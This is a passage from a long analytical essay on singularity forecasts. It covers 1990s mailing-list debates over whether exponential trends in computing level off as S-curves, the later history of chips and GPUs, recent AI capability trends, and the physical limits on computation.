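Clemmensen argued that it was illogical to agree with any date a decade ahead, including his own. He said that because technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the necessary change will happen in the final year, so there will be little to see beforehand. But under exponential growth, the final year contributes more than half of the total only if the doubling time is shorter than a year. If a quantity doubles every d years, the last year's share of everything achieved so far is 1 − 2^(−1/d), which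 is 29% for a doubling time of two years.

Yudkowsky arrived at 2008 by extrapolating the trend in forecast dates. As he remembered it, the expected date was 2035 in 1980 and 2020 in 1995, so it moved one year closer each year. At that pace, the forecast date would equal the current date when 2035 − (t − 1980) = t, which is halfway through 2007. Yudkowsky found the argument "strangely compelling", though perhaps he was half joking. The extrapolation uses two points, and he wasn't sure whether the earlier one dated from 1980 or 1984.

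Hal Finney replied that in his experience the singularity "stays about 20-30 years in the future", and that AI had been that far away since the 1950s. He argued that people can guess what technology will do in the next ten years but have no idea what it will do beyond twenty, so they predict wonders for that later period. He cited the film *2001*, whose lunar bases and manned mission to Jupiter had not seemed implausible in 1968, and Stine's curve, where "we saw a levelling off" instead of infinite speed. He also doubted that silicon chips could keep improving at the same pace for another decade.

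Finney's explanation accounts for why such dates tend to be too early, but how far ahead forecasters set them has varied more than he thought. Four of the five dates in the table were less than twenty years ahead, and the fifth, Vinge's range, began only twelve years ahead. Hans Moravec's 1988 forecasts, which Finney himself quoted, put enough computing power for human-level AI in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030, up to 42 years away. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in 2020 put the first general AI in 2062, also 42 years away. By late 2026 some forecasts were for dates very close at hand. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems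 develop their own successors, less than a year away.

Another member, Michael Lorrey, argued in the open discussion that the singularity would always be in the future because people's understanding would grow as they approached it. This claim differs from Finney's, and no one can test it by waiting for a particular date. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see only a moving horizon, but he thought the change would be too great for "horizon" to be the right word for anyone else.

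At the end of 2026, four years remain in Vinge's window. His looser wording, "within thirty years", ran out in March 2023, but he wrote in the same paper that he would be surprised by a date after 2030, so the later limit is the fairer test. Superhuman intelligence in his strong sense has not arrived. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of the AI company Anthropic, where researchers still used their own models mainly as assistants, not replacements. Vinge's forecast has still held up far better than Stine's. In 2020 the median Metaculus forecaster expected even general AI to arrive 32 years after Vinge's window closes, and recent progress has made a date before 2031 much easier to defend.

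### Forecasts that a trend is about to bend

People who predict a slowdown also have a poor record. Scott Alexander collected examples in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which criticizes the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He grants that the slogan is true and gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each reached a limit, and the record has stood at about 3,500 km/h because nobody found it worth paying for something faster. He objects to people using the slogan as if growth had to level off now.

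The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling in country after country. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency, repeatedly predicted that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander's favourite case is the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons early in 2026, because the next AI model released was far above it. A more detailed version they had also tried, with one S-curve for basic language models and another for reasoning, likewise projected that AI capabilities would plateau in the near future.

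Alexander argues that the best way to predict a bend in a trend is to understand the process behind it, as epidemiologists do when they know how many people a disease can still infect. For processes nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. If an observer encounters a T-year-old trend at a random moment in its life, the chance that it ends within another s years is s/(T + s). Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

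The same rule only partly supports long forecasts. Moore's law was 28 years old in 1993, so the rule gives it a 28/65, or 43%, chance of lasting another 37 years, to the end of Vinge's window. That figure would not have justified treating the trend as permanent or expecting it to level off in any particular year.

The best reply to Alexander is that people don't observe trends at random moments. If Chislenko was right that people notice trends when the trends are about to peak, Lindy's law will overestimate how long those trends have left. The law works for things whose lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, and nobody has shown that periods of exponential growth do. Alexander himself wonders what the assumption means for AI. His cases also cannot show how often predicted bends in a trend fail to arrive, since he chose cases where the forecasters were wrong. An equally bad list could be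 made of forecasts that growth would continue, starting with Stine's and von Foerster's.

Both lists support Alexander's demand that anyone who predicts a slowdown explain what will cause it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, gave such an explanation. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of all computing use, it could no longer grow so much faster than the total.

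METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise every year. The best public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That is more than four times the highest ceiling compatible with the logistic fit by Ge and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because METR used new and harder tasks.

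The growth rate is more informative than the level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour, which implies a doubling every 6 months. The rise to 27 hours by November 2026 implies a doubling every 4.2 months. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls, so this acceleration is evidence against any simple logistic, whatever its ceiling. It is compatible with the mixed curve, whose percentage growth rate rises at first.

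Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration in several metrics after the first reasoning models came out in 2024. According to Infobae, METR's review of Anthropic estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident of this, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

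All of these measures favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and a trend could continue there while AI performance on ordinary work improved more slowly. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening. He compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with extrapolations of METR's chart, and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the extrapolations imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete in its own work at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly than extrapolated.

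Naam's evidence is a strong objection to reading METR's chart as a measure of everything AI can do. But growing more slowly than a benchmark is different from slowing down. Detecting a slowdown in real research would require comparing OpenAI's growth from June to October with its growth over earlier periods, and five months is too short for that.

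## When one technology levels off and another replaces it

In October 1997 members of the Extropians list argued about whether computer chips were close to their ceiling. The discussion soon turned to what might replace chips, and so to the third premise of the S-curve argument, that no successor technology raises the ceiling above the threshold.

### Finney's wall

Finney expected computer technology to hit "a big wall" within ten years. Chipmakers improve silicon chips by making their parts smaller, but he thought the chemistry of silicon sets a minimum voltage. The electric field across a part is the voltage divided by the distance across it, so shrinking the part without lowering the voltage eventually makes the field too strong. Something else would then have to replace silicon, and he saw no practical candidate.

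Finney pointed out that the speed of sewing machines had once seemed to grow exponentially, and then it reached a limit. He called this pattern "our old friend, the S curve". He thought computers might level off a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above those of 1997 while progress continued elsewhere, with biotechnology and perhaps materials science becoming the hot fields of 2010.

Brian Atkins, who was fairly new to the list, replied a few hours later that an S-curve describes a single technology. He said copper wiring and X-ray lithography, which prints finer circuits by using shorter wavelengths, would keep the industry going for ten years. After that there were optical logic gates, quantum computers and quantum dots, all of which had worked in laboratories, though none was close to replacing a Pentium. Atkins admitted that he was "a software guy not hardware", but he expected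 hardware to keep improving for at least twenty more years. He thought the important question was whether people could keep finding more powerful technologies.

The next day Broderick posted a passage from his book *The Spike* in which Hans Moravec explained why chip engineers tend to be pessimistic. Moravec said they see every problem with the current method and are too busy to study the alternatives. Radical alternatives can't compete while conventional chips keep improving, but they overtake those chips as soon as progress slows. Moravec saw no reason for a slowdown for several decades. He also reported that personal computers had sped up from 10 million instructions per second in 1993 to 30 million in 1995 and over 100 million in 1997. That is a doubling about every 1.2 years, but four years of fast growth are no evidence of where the limit is. Broderick was more careful, writing that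 "every curve saturates" and finding it only plausible that new curves would continue the growth.

Finney then asked what Moore's law stated, because he had found sources that gave doubling times of one year, 18 months and two years. Over thirty years, doubling every year gives about 33,000 times as much growth as doubling every two years.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Vinge had given a more general version of Atkins's answer in a talk in San Diego in February 1995. According to Broderick, Vinge agreed that exponential growth within any one process must end, but said that successful technologies "are usually a superposition of saturating curves of the individual technologies". He expected computing trends to continue for another three decades. Vinge (2005) used the same picture in slides for a later talk, with hardware improvement lying on top of the curves of individual technologies.

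The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this pattern central to his case. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law is an S-curve and said it would end by 2019. But he expected a sixth technology, three-dimensional circuits, to take over, since a new technology had replaced the old one four times before.

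A small example shows what this requires. Suppose that technologies A, B and C have ceilings of 1, 32 and 1,024. Each follows a logistic curve and doubles about once a year while it is far below its ceiling. They reach half their ceilings in years 0, 10 and 20. In year t, B is therefore at 32/(1 + 2^(10 − t)), and the formulas for A and C have the same form.

| Year | A | B | C | Sum | Sum if C is ten years late | Sum if C's ceiling is 64 |
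|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 63.1 | 32.1 | 34.0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 32.0 | 512 | 545 | 34.0 | 65.0 |

When C arrives on time, the sum grows 32-fold between years 5 and 15, doubling every two years on average. It grows in waves, by a factor of 3.5 to 3.7 in some five-year periods and about 9 in others, but a long chain of such waves looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic graph. If C is ten years late, the sum rises by only 6% between years 15 and 20 and doesn't reach 545 until year 30. If C is on time but its ceiling is only twice B's, the sum can never exceed 97.

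C's starting level matters as much as its starting date. Halving that level delays C by a year, so if C starts at a thousandth of the planned level, it is about ten years late. C also has to double every year to sustain a sum that doubles every two years, because it starts far behind B and has to overtake it. C is worse than B until year 15. If Moravec was right that alternatives can't compete while the conventional technology is improving, someone has to pay for C's development until then.

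Even if C arrives on time, the three technologies together never exceed 1,057. Growth stays exponential only as long as new technologies keep arriving, and physics may also set a final limit.

Kurzweil's mathematical model includes neither a ceiling for a technology nor a successor to it, so it can't show that successors will arrive on time. He assumed that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, W, so V = aW. He also assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = bV. Substituting gives dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, W grows even faster.

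The philosopher John Searle, reviewing *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, quoted Kurzweil's prediction that another technology would take over from Moore's law "without missing a beat". Searle observed that the prediction rested on two laws Kurzweil had invented. Four past successions are some evidence for a fifth, but Stine's speed curve had also continued through several successions before it failed.

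### Why a successor might be late or never come

Carl Feynman had made the best case against relying on successor technologies three months before Finney's post. Feynman (1997), in *thechnology* [sic], wrote that American canals grew exponentially from 1790 to 1836, railways from 1830 to 1890 and paved roads from 1900 to 1950, and that each then levelled off. He added that commercial air transport had improved exponentially until 1970 but had made essentially no progress since, because of noise, pollution and oil politics, which nobody had expected to be barriers. When another member said there was no reason why other technologies should not surpass the Pentium, Feynman answered that there was also no reason why they should keep to the pace of Moore's law, and that they might come faster or slower.

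He expected the barrier for chips to be money. Each generation needed a factory that cost twice as much as the last, and prices had stayed down only because sales grew equally fast. In three generations a factory would cost more than about $10 billion, which he thought was the most a single commercial venture could raise. The fastest Pentium might therefore stay at 500 MHz for decades. Intel could build faster chips but couldn't sell them at a profit, because buyers would find it cheaper to use several processors in one machine.

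His dates were wrong. He imagined financing for a $12 billion Intel factory collapsing in 2001, but a new factory still cost only about $2 billion in April 2002, and companies have since built factories that cost more than $10 billion. He was still right that rising costs can stop a technology well before it reaches physical limits.

At the 1998 symposium, Sandberg suggested that a delay could remove the demand for a technology altogether. Moore's law seemed to predict chips with nanoscale parts around 2020. If they were slightly harder to make than people expected and came in 2030, the industry might lower its expectations and write more efficient software rather than wait, or it might turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel. By 2030 it could have moved so far in another direction that nobody wanted the nanoscale chips, even though they had become feasible. In the table,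 by contrast, a late C only delays the sum by ten years, after which the sum catches up with the old level.

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether there had ever been a regular exponential. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he used Intel's own figures to show that the number of transistors on its processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 of the 1980s, and about every 54 months within the Pentium families. If the number had doubled every 18 months from 2,250 in 1971, a processor in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4, which had 42 million. A two-year doubling time is off by only about 10 million, so Tuomi's figures contradict the popular 18-month version of the law much more than Moore's own two-year version of 1975.

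Tuomi also examined prices. In one set of quality-adjusted estimates, the price of desktop computing halved every 50 months from 1976 to 1989, every 28 months in the early 1990s and every 24 months in the late 1990s. Another estimate for 1995 to 2000 was 53 months. He concluded that nobody knew how to measure such prices properly. He wrote that exponential growth in the real world "usually ends when it starts to matter," and pointed out that new markets had repeatedly restored the industry's growth when it faltered: digital clocks and calculators, then larger computers, then the IBM PC, then the Internet.

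Kurzweil had already answered the transistor figures in his essay of the year before. He thought transistor count was the wrong measure, since designers also gain speed in other ways, and preferred computing speed per dollar. This is a fair reply about transistors, but Tuomi's price estimates also show slower improvement than Kurzweil's yearly doubling. The two men were measuring different things, because the price studies valued a whole computer and Kurzweil counted only instructions per second.

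The S-curve argument depends less on the exact doubling time than on whether growth continues, so Tuomi's slower figures would postpone the singularity without preventing it. Broderick also had doubts about fitted exponentials, and joked that people choose them because they are the simplest curve to try after a straight line.

By October 2004 one of the curves was flattening. Members of the list's successor were discussing a slowdown in Moore's law that month, and Christian Weisgerber referred them to Tuomi's paper.

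### What happened to computer chips

For about thirty years smaller transistors had also been faster without making chips hotter. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*, a 2024 survey, explains this with a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM identified in the early 1970s: each new manufacturing process halved both the area and the power consumption of a transistor. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If its length and width shrink by 30%, C and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values, while f can rise to 1/0.7 of its old value. Power and area both fall to about half, so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.

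If the voltage can't fall, the same calculation has each transistor using as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. This is roughly what happened. According to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), Dennard's rule broke down around 2006, because transistors' threshold voltage doesn't shrink in proportion and because current leaks through them. Intel had already cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) attributes the cancellation of a 4 GHz chip that year to the awkward cooling it would have needed.

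Clock speeds were about 3 GHz in 2008 and had reached only 5 to 6 GHz by 2022, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). Doubling every two years would have taken them to 384 GHz.

Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores at half the frequency can do the same work as one core at full frequency, provided the work divides evenly. If the lower frequency allows the voltage to fall by 20%, the pair uses 64% of the single core's power (2 × 0.5 × 0.8²). But programmers have to divide the work, and some of it can't be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

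Transistors kept shrinking, but more slowly. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, puts the doubling time of transistor density at more than three years, up from the two years Moore gave in 1975. The evidence on cost is thinner. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) reports that the number of transistors per dollar was still doubling every 18 to 24 months. If density doubles only every three years, the cost of a given area of chip would have to fall by at least 11% a year. Chip factories and processes kept getting more expensive, so that is hard to believe, and the cost per transistor has probably been falling more slowly than the 2019 figure implies.

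Computing power per dollar improved much more than clock speed, thanks to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the dominant maker, first designed them for games and other graphics. AI programs mostly multiply big tables of numbers, and this work divides well among many small processors. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. The speed of each year's best GPU at 16-bit arithmetic, which AI programs use heavily, grew by 68.7% a year. It doubled every 1.3 years, only slightly slower than the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s.

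Launch prices of the same GPUs rose by 22.7% a year. Dividing the speed trend by the price trend gives growth in speed per dollar of about 37% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, found doubling times of 2.07 years for the models that AI researchers typically used and 2.95 years for top models. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, is that the performance an average dollar bought grew faster, by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, repeats this estimate.

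Recent growth has come in waves, as in the table. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Someone who fitted an S-curve in mid-2024 could have mistaken the gap between two generations for a ceiling.

But some of the gains behind these figures can't be repeated. Nvidia raised speed about tenfold by adding support for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers in 2017. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that a GPU needed 14.14 joules for a trillion 16-bit operations in 2016, 1.28 in 2020 and 0.44 in 2024. Energy use fell by 45% a year in the first four years and by 23% a year in the next four. This is what one would expect if the special circuits gave a large one-time gain, though three chips are too few to establish a trend.

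Other kinds of computing have not kept up. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor, doubled only every 2.7 years in the best GPUs, so processors increasingly risk waiting for data. Performance at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, peaked in 2022 and has fallen since, because Nvidia gives the space on its chips to AI. The best GPU of 2025 also draws 1,100 watts, compared with 171 in 2007. In Sandberg's terms, the industry has taken another direction. It did so because of heat, some fifteen years before the delay he imagined.

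### Who was right about chips

Finney was right about the wall, if we take it to be the limit that stopped clock speeds from rising. He predicted it would come in ten years, and it came in seven to nine. He also correctly expected the cause to be that voltage could not keep falling, although he worried about electric fields and the actual problem was heat. He was right that no replacement for silicon was near. Copper wiring did become standard, as Atkins expected, but optical gates, quantum computers and quantum dots have not replaced silicon chips in almost thirty years.

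Finney wrongly inferred a ceiling on computing performance from a limit on silicon's parts. The speed of the best GPU rose 68.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, or about 12,000-fold in total, all after his ten years were up. His inference failed because processors can divide some tasks among themselves. A thousand sewing machines can't finish one seam a thousand times sooner, but a thousand processors can multiply large tables of numbers nearly a thousand times faster than one. Computers have behaved much more like sewing machines on programs that must run in sequence.

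Carl Feynman's predicted ceiling of 500 MHz for clock speeds was too low by a factor of about ten, but he was right that clock speeds could stay nearly level for decades and that buyers would turn to machines with several processors. Vinge's prediction of three more decades of growth, a period that ended in 2025, held up well for computing power per dollar.

Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing power would keep growing after transistors became harder to shrink, but he overestimated the pace. He expected $1,000 (about $1,800 in 2025 dollars) to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, his estimate for a human brain. By Epoch AI's figures, that sum bought AI chips capable of about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit calculations per second in early 2023, roughly 160 times too few. At 49% growth a year, hardware would take nearly thirteen years to close that gap. The three-dimensional circuits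 he predicted have arrived mainly as stacked memory.

For the kind of computing that AI uses, the third premise has failed so far. A successor arrived just as Dennard's rule was breaking down, when Nvidia released its first GPUs for general computing in 2006. Neither Atkins nor Moravec had named graphics chips among the candidates. Moravec's general confidence that alternatives would appear proved more accurate than anyone's list of them. The outcome was partly lucky, because people who bought computer games had paid for the GPU's early development years before it was useful for AI.

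## Physical limits on technology as a whole

Another member, Anton Sherwood (1997), answered Atkins the same day in October 1997. He wrote in *sigmoidia* that new technologies can't replace old ones forever, because energy, temperature and quantum mechanics limit what any computer can do. If he was right, there is a ceiling that no new technology can raise, and the important question is whether it lies below the threshold for superhuman intelligence.

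### One S-curve for all technology

Members of the list had argued about the same thing two weeks earlier. Yudkowsky had written that Moore's law was the only law that would last, and Damien Sullivan asked him whether he really didn't believe in sigmoid curves. Yudkowsky answered that such curves apply to specific technologies, not to whole fields. Keith Elis similarly saw an S-curve as a single step in the evolution of technology, and thought an augmented intelligence could always make another advance, with "an entirely new sigmoid curve."

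Sandberg replied to Elis that technology as a whole probably follows an S-curve too. The laws of physics set its ceiling, which he thought was very high, and technology has to level off there eventually. In a later paper, Sandberg argued that a civilisation would get that far because its parts compete for limited resources, so they keep expanding until physics or technology stops them.

The next day Sandberg offered 1 + tanh(t) as a formula for the curve. This is a logistic function, since 1 + tanh(t) = 2/(1 + e^(−2t)), with a ceiling of 2 and an inflexion point at t = 0. He pointed out that the model doesn't fix the slope at that point, which could be gentle or nearly vertical. In the more general formula 1 + tanh(st), s sets the steepness without changing the ceiling. The rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 2.2/s years, which is 220 years if s is 0.01 and eight days if s is 100.

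At the 1998 symposium, Peter McCluskey said he liked the idea of a singularity because it moves people from expecting steady, linear progress to a more S-shaped expectation. He disliked the word because its mathematical sense encourages people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a square wave, a sudden jump from one level to another. Yudkowsky strongly doubted that there was an unbreakable limit, but if there was one, he expected something close to the square wave, with progress hitting the limit and flattening instantly, like a hyperbola spliced to a constant. The mixed curve has almost this shape. In Sandberg's formula, the S-curve and the square wave differ only in the value of s. McCluskey's preference for the S-curve is a sensible caution against wild forecasts, but the existence of a limit would not be evidence for it.

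Sandberg made an exception for culture and information, which he thought might grow without limit. Felix Ungman objected that both need technology and so can't keep developing once technology stops. But a civilisation that can no longer improve its memory chips can still make more of them, as long as it has room and materials.

### How fast a civilisation's information can grow

Sandberg claimed that in the long run a civilisation's information can grow only as t³, the cube of time. He assumed that nothing travels faster than light and that a given volume can hold only so much information. A civilisation that spreads from one point for a time t occupies at most a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light. If each cubic metre holds at most ρ bits, its total information is at most

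I(t) = (4/3)πρc³t³

A quantity that grows as t³, with t in years, has a growth rate of 3/t a year, which is 3% after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000. Every exponential eventually overtakes such a curve, so exponential growth has to stop once the civilisation has filled all the space it can reach. Sandberg had made the same argument in November 1996 and added that the exponential phase could still last a very long time.

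The limit on information comes from physicist Jacob Bekenstein's bound, which Sandberg explained to a member who had conceded the argument without understanding the term. In quantum mechanics, nobody can tell apart two states that are too similar, so a region with finite energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. The most information it can hold is proportional to its radius times its energy. Sandberg called this bound very loose, and it would allow about two million bits in a single hydrogen atom.

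The bound gives t⁴ when applied to a whole civilisation at constant density, because energy grows as the cube of the radius. To get t³, one has to apply it to each cubic metre separately and add up the results. Gravity makes the real limit stricter. A mass M collapses into a black hole if its radius is less than 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant. A ball of computers as dense as water would reach that point at a radius of 400 million kilometres, which light crosses in 22 minutes. A larger civilisation therefore has to spread its matter more thinly.

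The largest mass that fits inside a sphere is therefore proportional to its radius, so radius multiplied by energy is proportional to the radius squared, and the physical maximum depends on surface area. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives the entropy of a black hole, which measures the information it can hold, as a quarter of its surface area in Planck units. The most information a civilisation can hold thus grows as t², or only as t if each kilogram can hold only a fixed number of bits. Sandberg's conclusion that exponential growth must end is therefore even safer than his formula suggests, at least in the flat, unexpanding space he assumed for simplicity.

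He also restricted the claim to the time before the Big Crunch, a possible final collapse of the universe. Sandberg had explained that in such a collapse the energy in a region might rise without limit, and the information it could hold would rise too. In 1998 astronomers found instead that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) explains that if this continues, only a finite volume is accessible even after infinite time. The t³ curve would then also level off, after billions of years, and Sandberg's exception for information would disappear.

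Wei Dai agreed that technology would level off but replied that "time does not matter if you are immortal". He thought the important question was whether the best possible technology allows a finite or an infinite amount of computation before the universe ends. If the amount is infinite, nobody needs to build a better galaxy-sized brain, because people can simulate one slowly, provided they have enough memory to hold it. His intuition was that the amount is finite, but he suspected that a lifetime of scarcity had limited his imagination. Sandberg leaned towards an infinite amount, joking that a mathematician expects every answer to be infinity, one or zero. He added that a civilisation might escape a finite limit by making new universes.

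Later physics has favoured Wei Dai's intuition. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that a civilisation can collect only finite energy and that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with it. Their later *Universal Limits on Computation* limits how long Moore's law can continue for any civilisation, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes this limit as 600 years. At one doubling every 18 months, that is 400 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10¹²⁰. But a civilisation can't expand more than 600 light-years from Earth in 600 years, so growth within that distance would have to slow much sooner.

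By Wei Dai's standard, the date of the singularity hardly matters, because a delay of a thousand years would reduce an immortal civilisation's total very little. The standard did not help people who wanted to know whether the singularity would come in their lifetimes.

### Tasks that no intelligence can perform

Physics and mathematics also rule out particular achievements, and Michael Nielsen gave the 1998 symposium several examples. If special relativity is correct, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signalling is very probably impossible. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so existing theories may imply other limits that no one has yet discovered.

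Another of Nielsen's examples was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding a circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. The circuit can be enormously larger than its description. For instance, 400-bit labels are enough to number 2⁴⁰⁰ gates, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. No intelligence could work through such a circuit gate by gate, and computer scientists have proved that no algorithm for ordinary computers solves the problem quickly in every case. Nielsen said that the proof also covered quantum computers, but in 1998 that limit on quantum computers was widely believed rather than proved.

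Vinge recalled having suggested, possibly through a character in a story, that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and measure objectively. He agreed that Nielsen's examples were clear exceptions.

These limits don't prevent superhuman intelligence, because a mind doesn't have to copy quantum states or solve Succinct Circuit Value to be much cleverer than a person. Nielsen was arguing mainly against the claim that the world after the singularity is unpredictable. If people can prove today that some tasks are impossible for any mind, they already know something about that world.

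### How far the ceiling is above the threshold

Half an hour after Sherwood's message, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected nanotechnology to make several huge leaps and level off at about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times the computing speed of 1997, with quantum computers adding still more. He didn't care "in the slightest" what kind of S-curve these technologies followed, because their ceiling was far above what a singularity would require.

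Physicists can estimate a limit on the energy efficiency of computing without knowing what future computers will look like. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures for each 8-bit arithmetic operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimates that the best chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so their efficiency could improve about three-million-fold.

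Even Landauer's limit can in principle be avoided, since it applies only to operations that lose information. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any computation without losing information. Lloyd therefore looked for the limits that remain. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a one-kilogram computer whose entire mass is available as energy, the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If the computer occupied one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits.

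Nobody is likely to build this machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and just removing its errors would take about as much power as the sun produces. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would produce heat at more than a hundred times the rate at which the Earth receives energy from sunlight, so it would have to avoid nearly all erasures.

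Estimates for the human brain are far below the physical limits. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime's learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁵ per second over thirty years. Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. The table compares these estimates with the limits, although Lloyd counts single-bit operations, which are simpler than the arithmetic in the other rows.

| Device | Operations per second |
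|---|---|
| Human brain, from Forethought's figure | 10¹⁵ |
| Human brain, Kurzweil's estimate | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,100-watt AI chip at 10¹³ operations per joule | 10¹⁶ |
| 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram converted entirely to energy (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

A brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, a computer using the same power could do the work of 30,000 brains by Kurzweil's estimate and 600,000 by Forethought's. The most pessimistic group at Vinge's 1992 workshop thought the largest machines might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If those machines performed about 10¹¹ operations per second, then by this estimate the brain performs 10²¹, and a computer at Landauer's limit would need 33 watts to match it. Today, 100,000 AI chips perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and the largest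 data centres have more chips than that.

The brain's existence is better evidence than any of these estimates. It shows that physics permits human-level intelligence in an object weighing about 1.4 kilograms, so the ceiling can be below the threshold only if evolution produced almost the best mind possible. That is very hard to believe, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres per second, millions of times slower than light. Forethought also points out that evolution searches blindly and that people differ considerably in ability. Faster hardware alone might produce only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and operation counts don't measure how much better than ours a mind's thinking could be. But nothing in the physics of computing suggests that human thought is the best possible.

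With margins this large, the physical limit causes almost no delay. Suppose that the computing power of a 20-watt computer follows a logistic curve towards Landauer's limit and at first doubles every two years. It would match Kurzweil's figure for the brain about 50 minutes later than it would under endless exponential growth. If superhuman intelligence needs a thousand times as much computing power, the delay is about five weeks. Real growth could slow much earlier than a logistic curve does, but the cause would then be cost or the difficulty of the research, not the physical limit.

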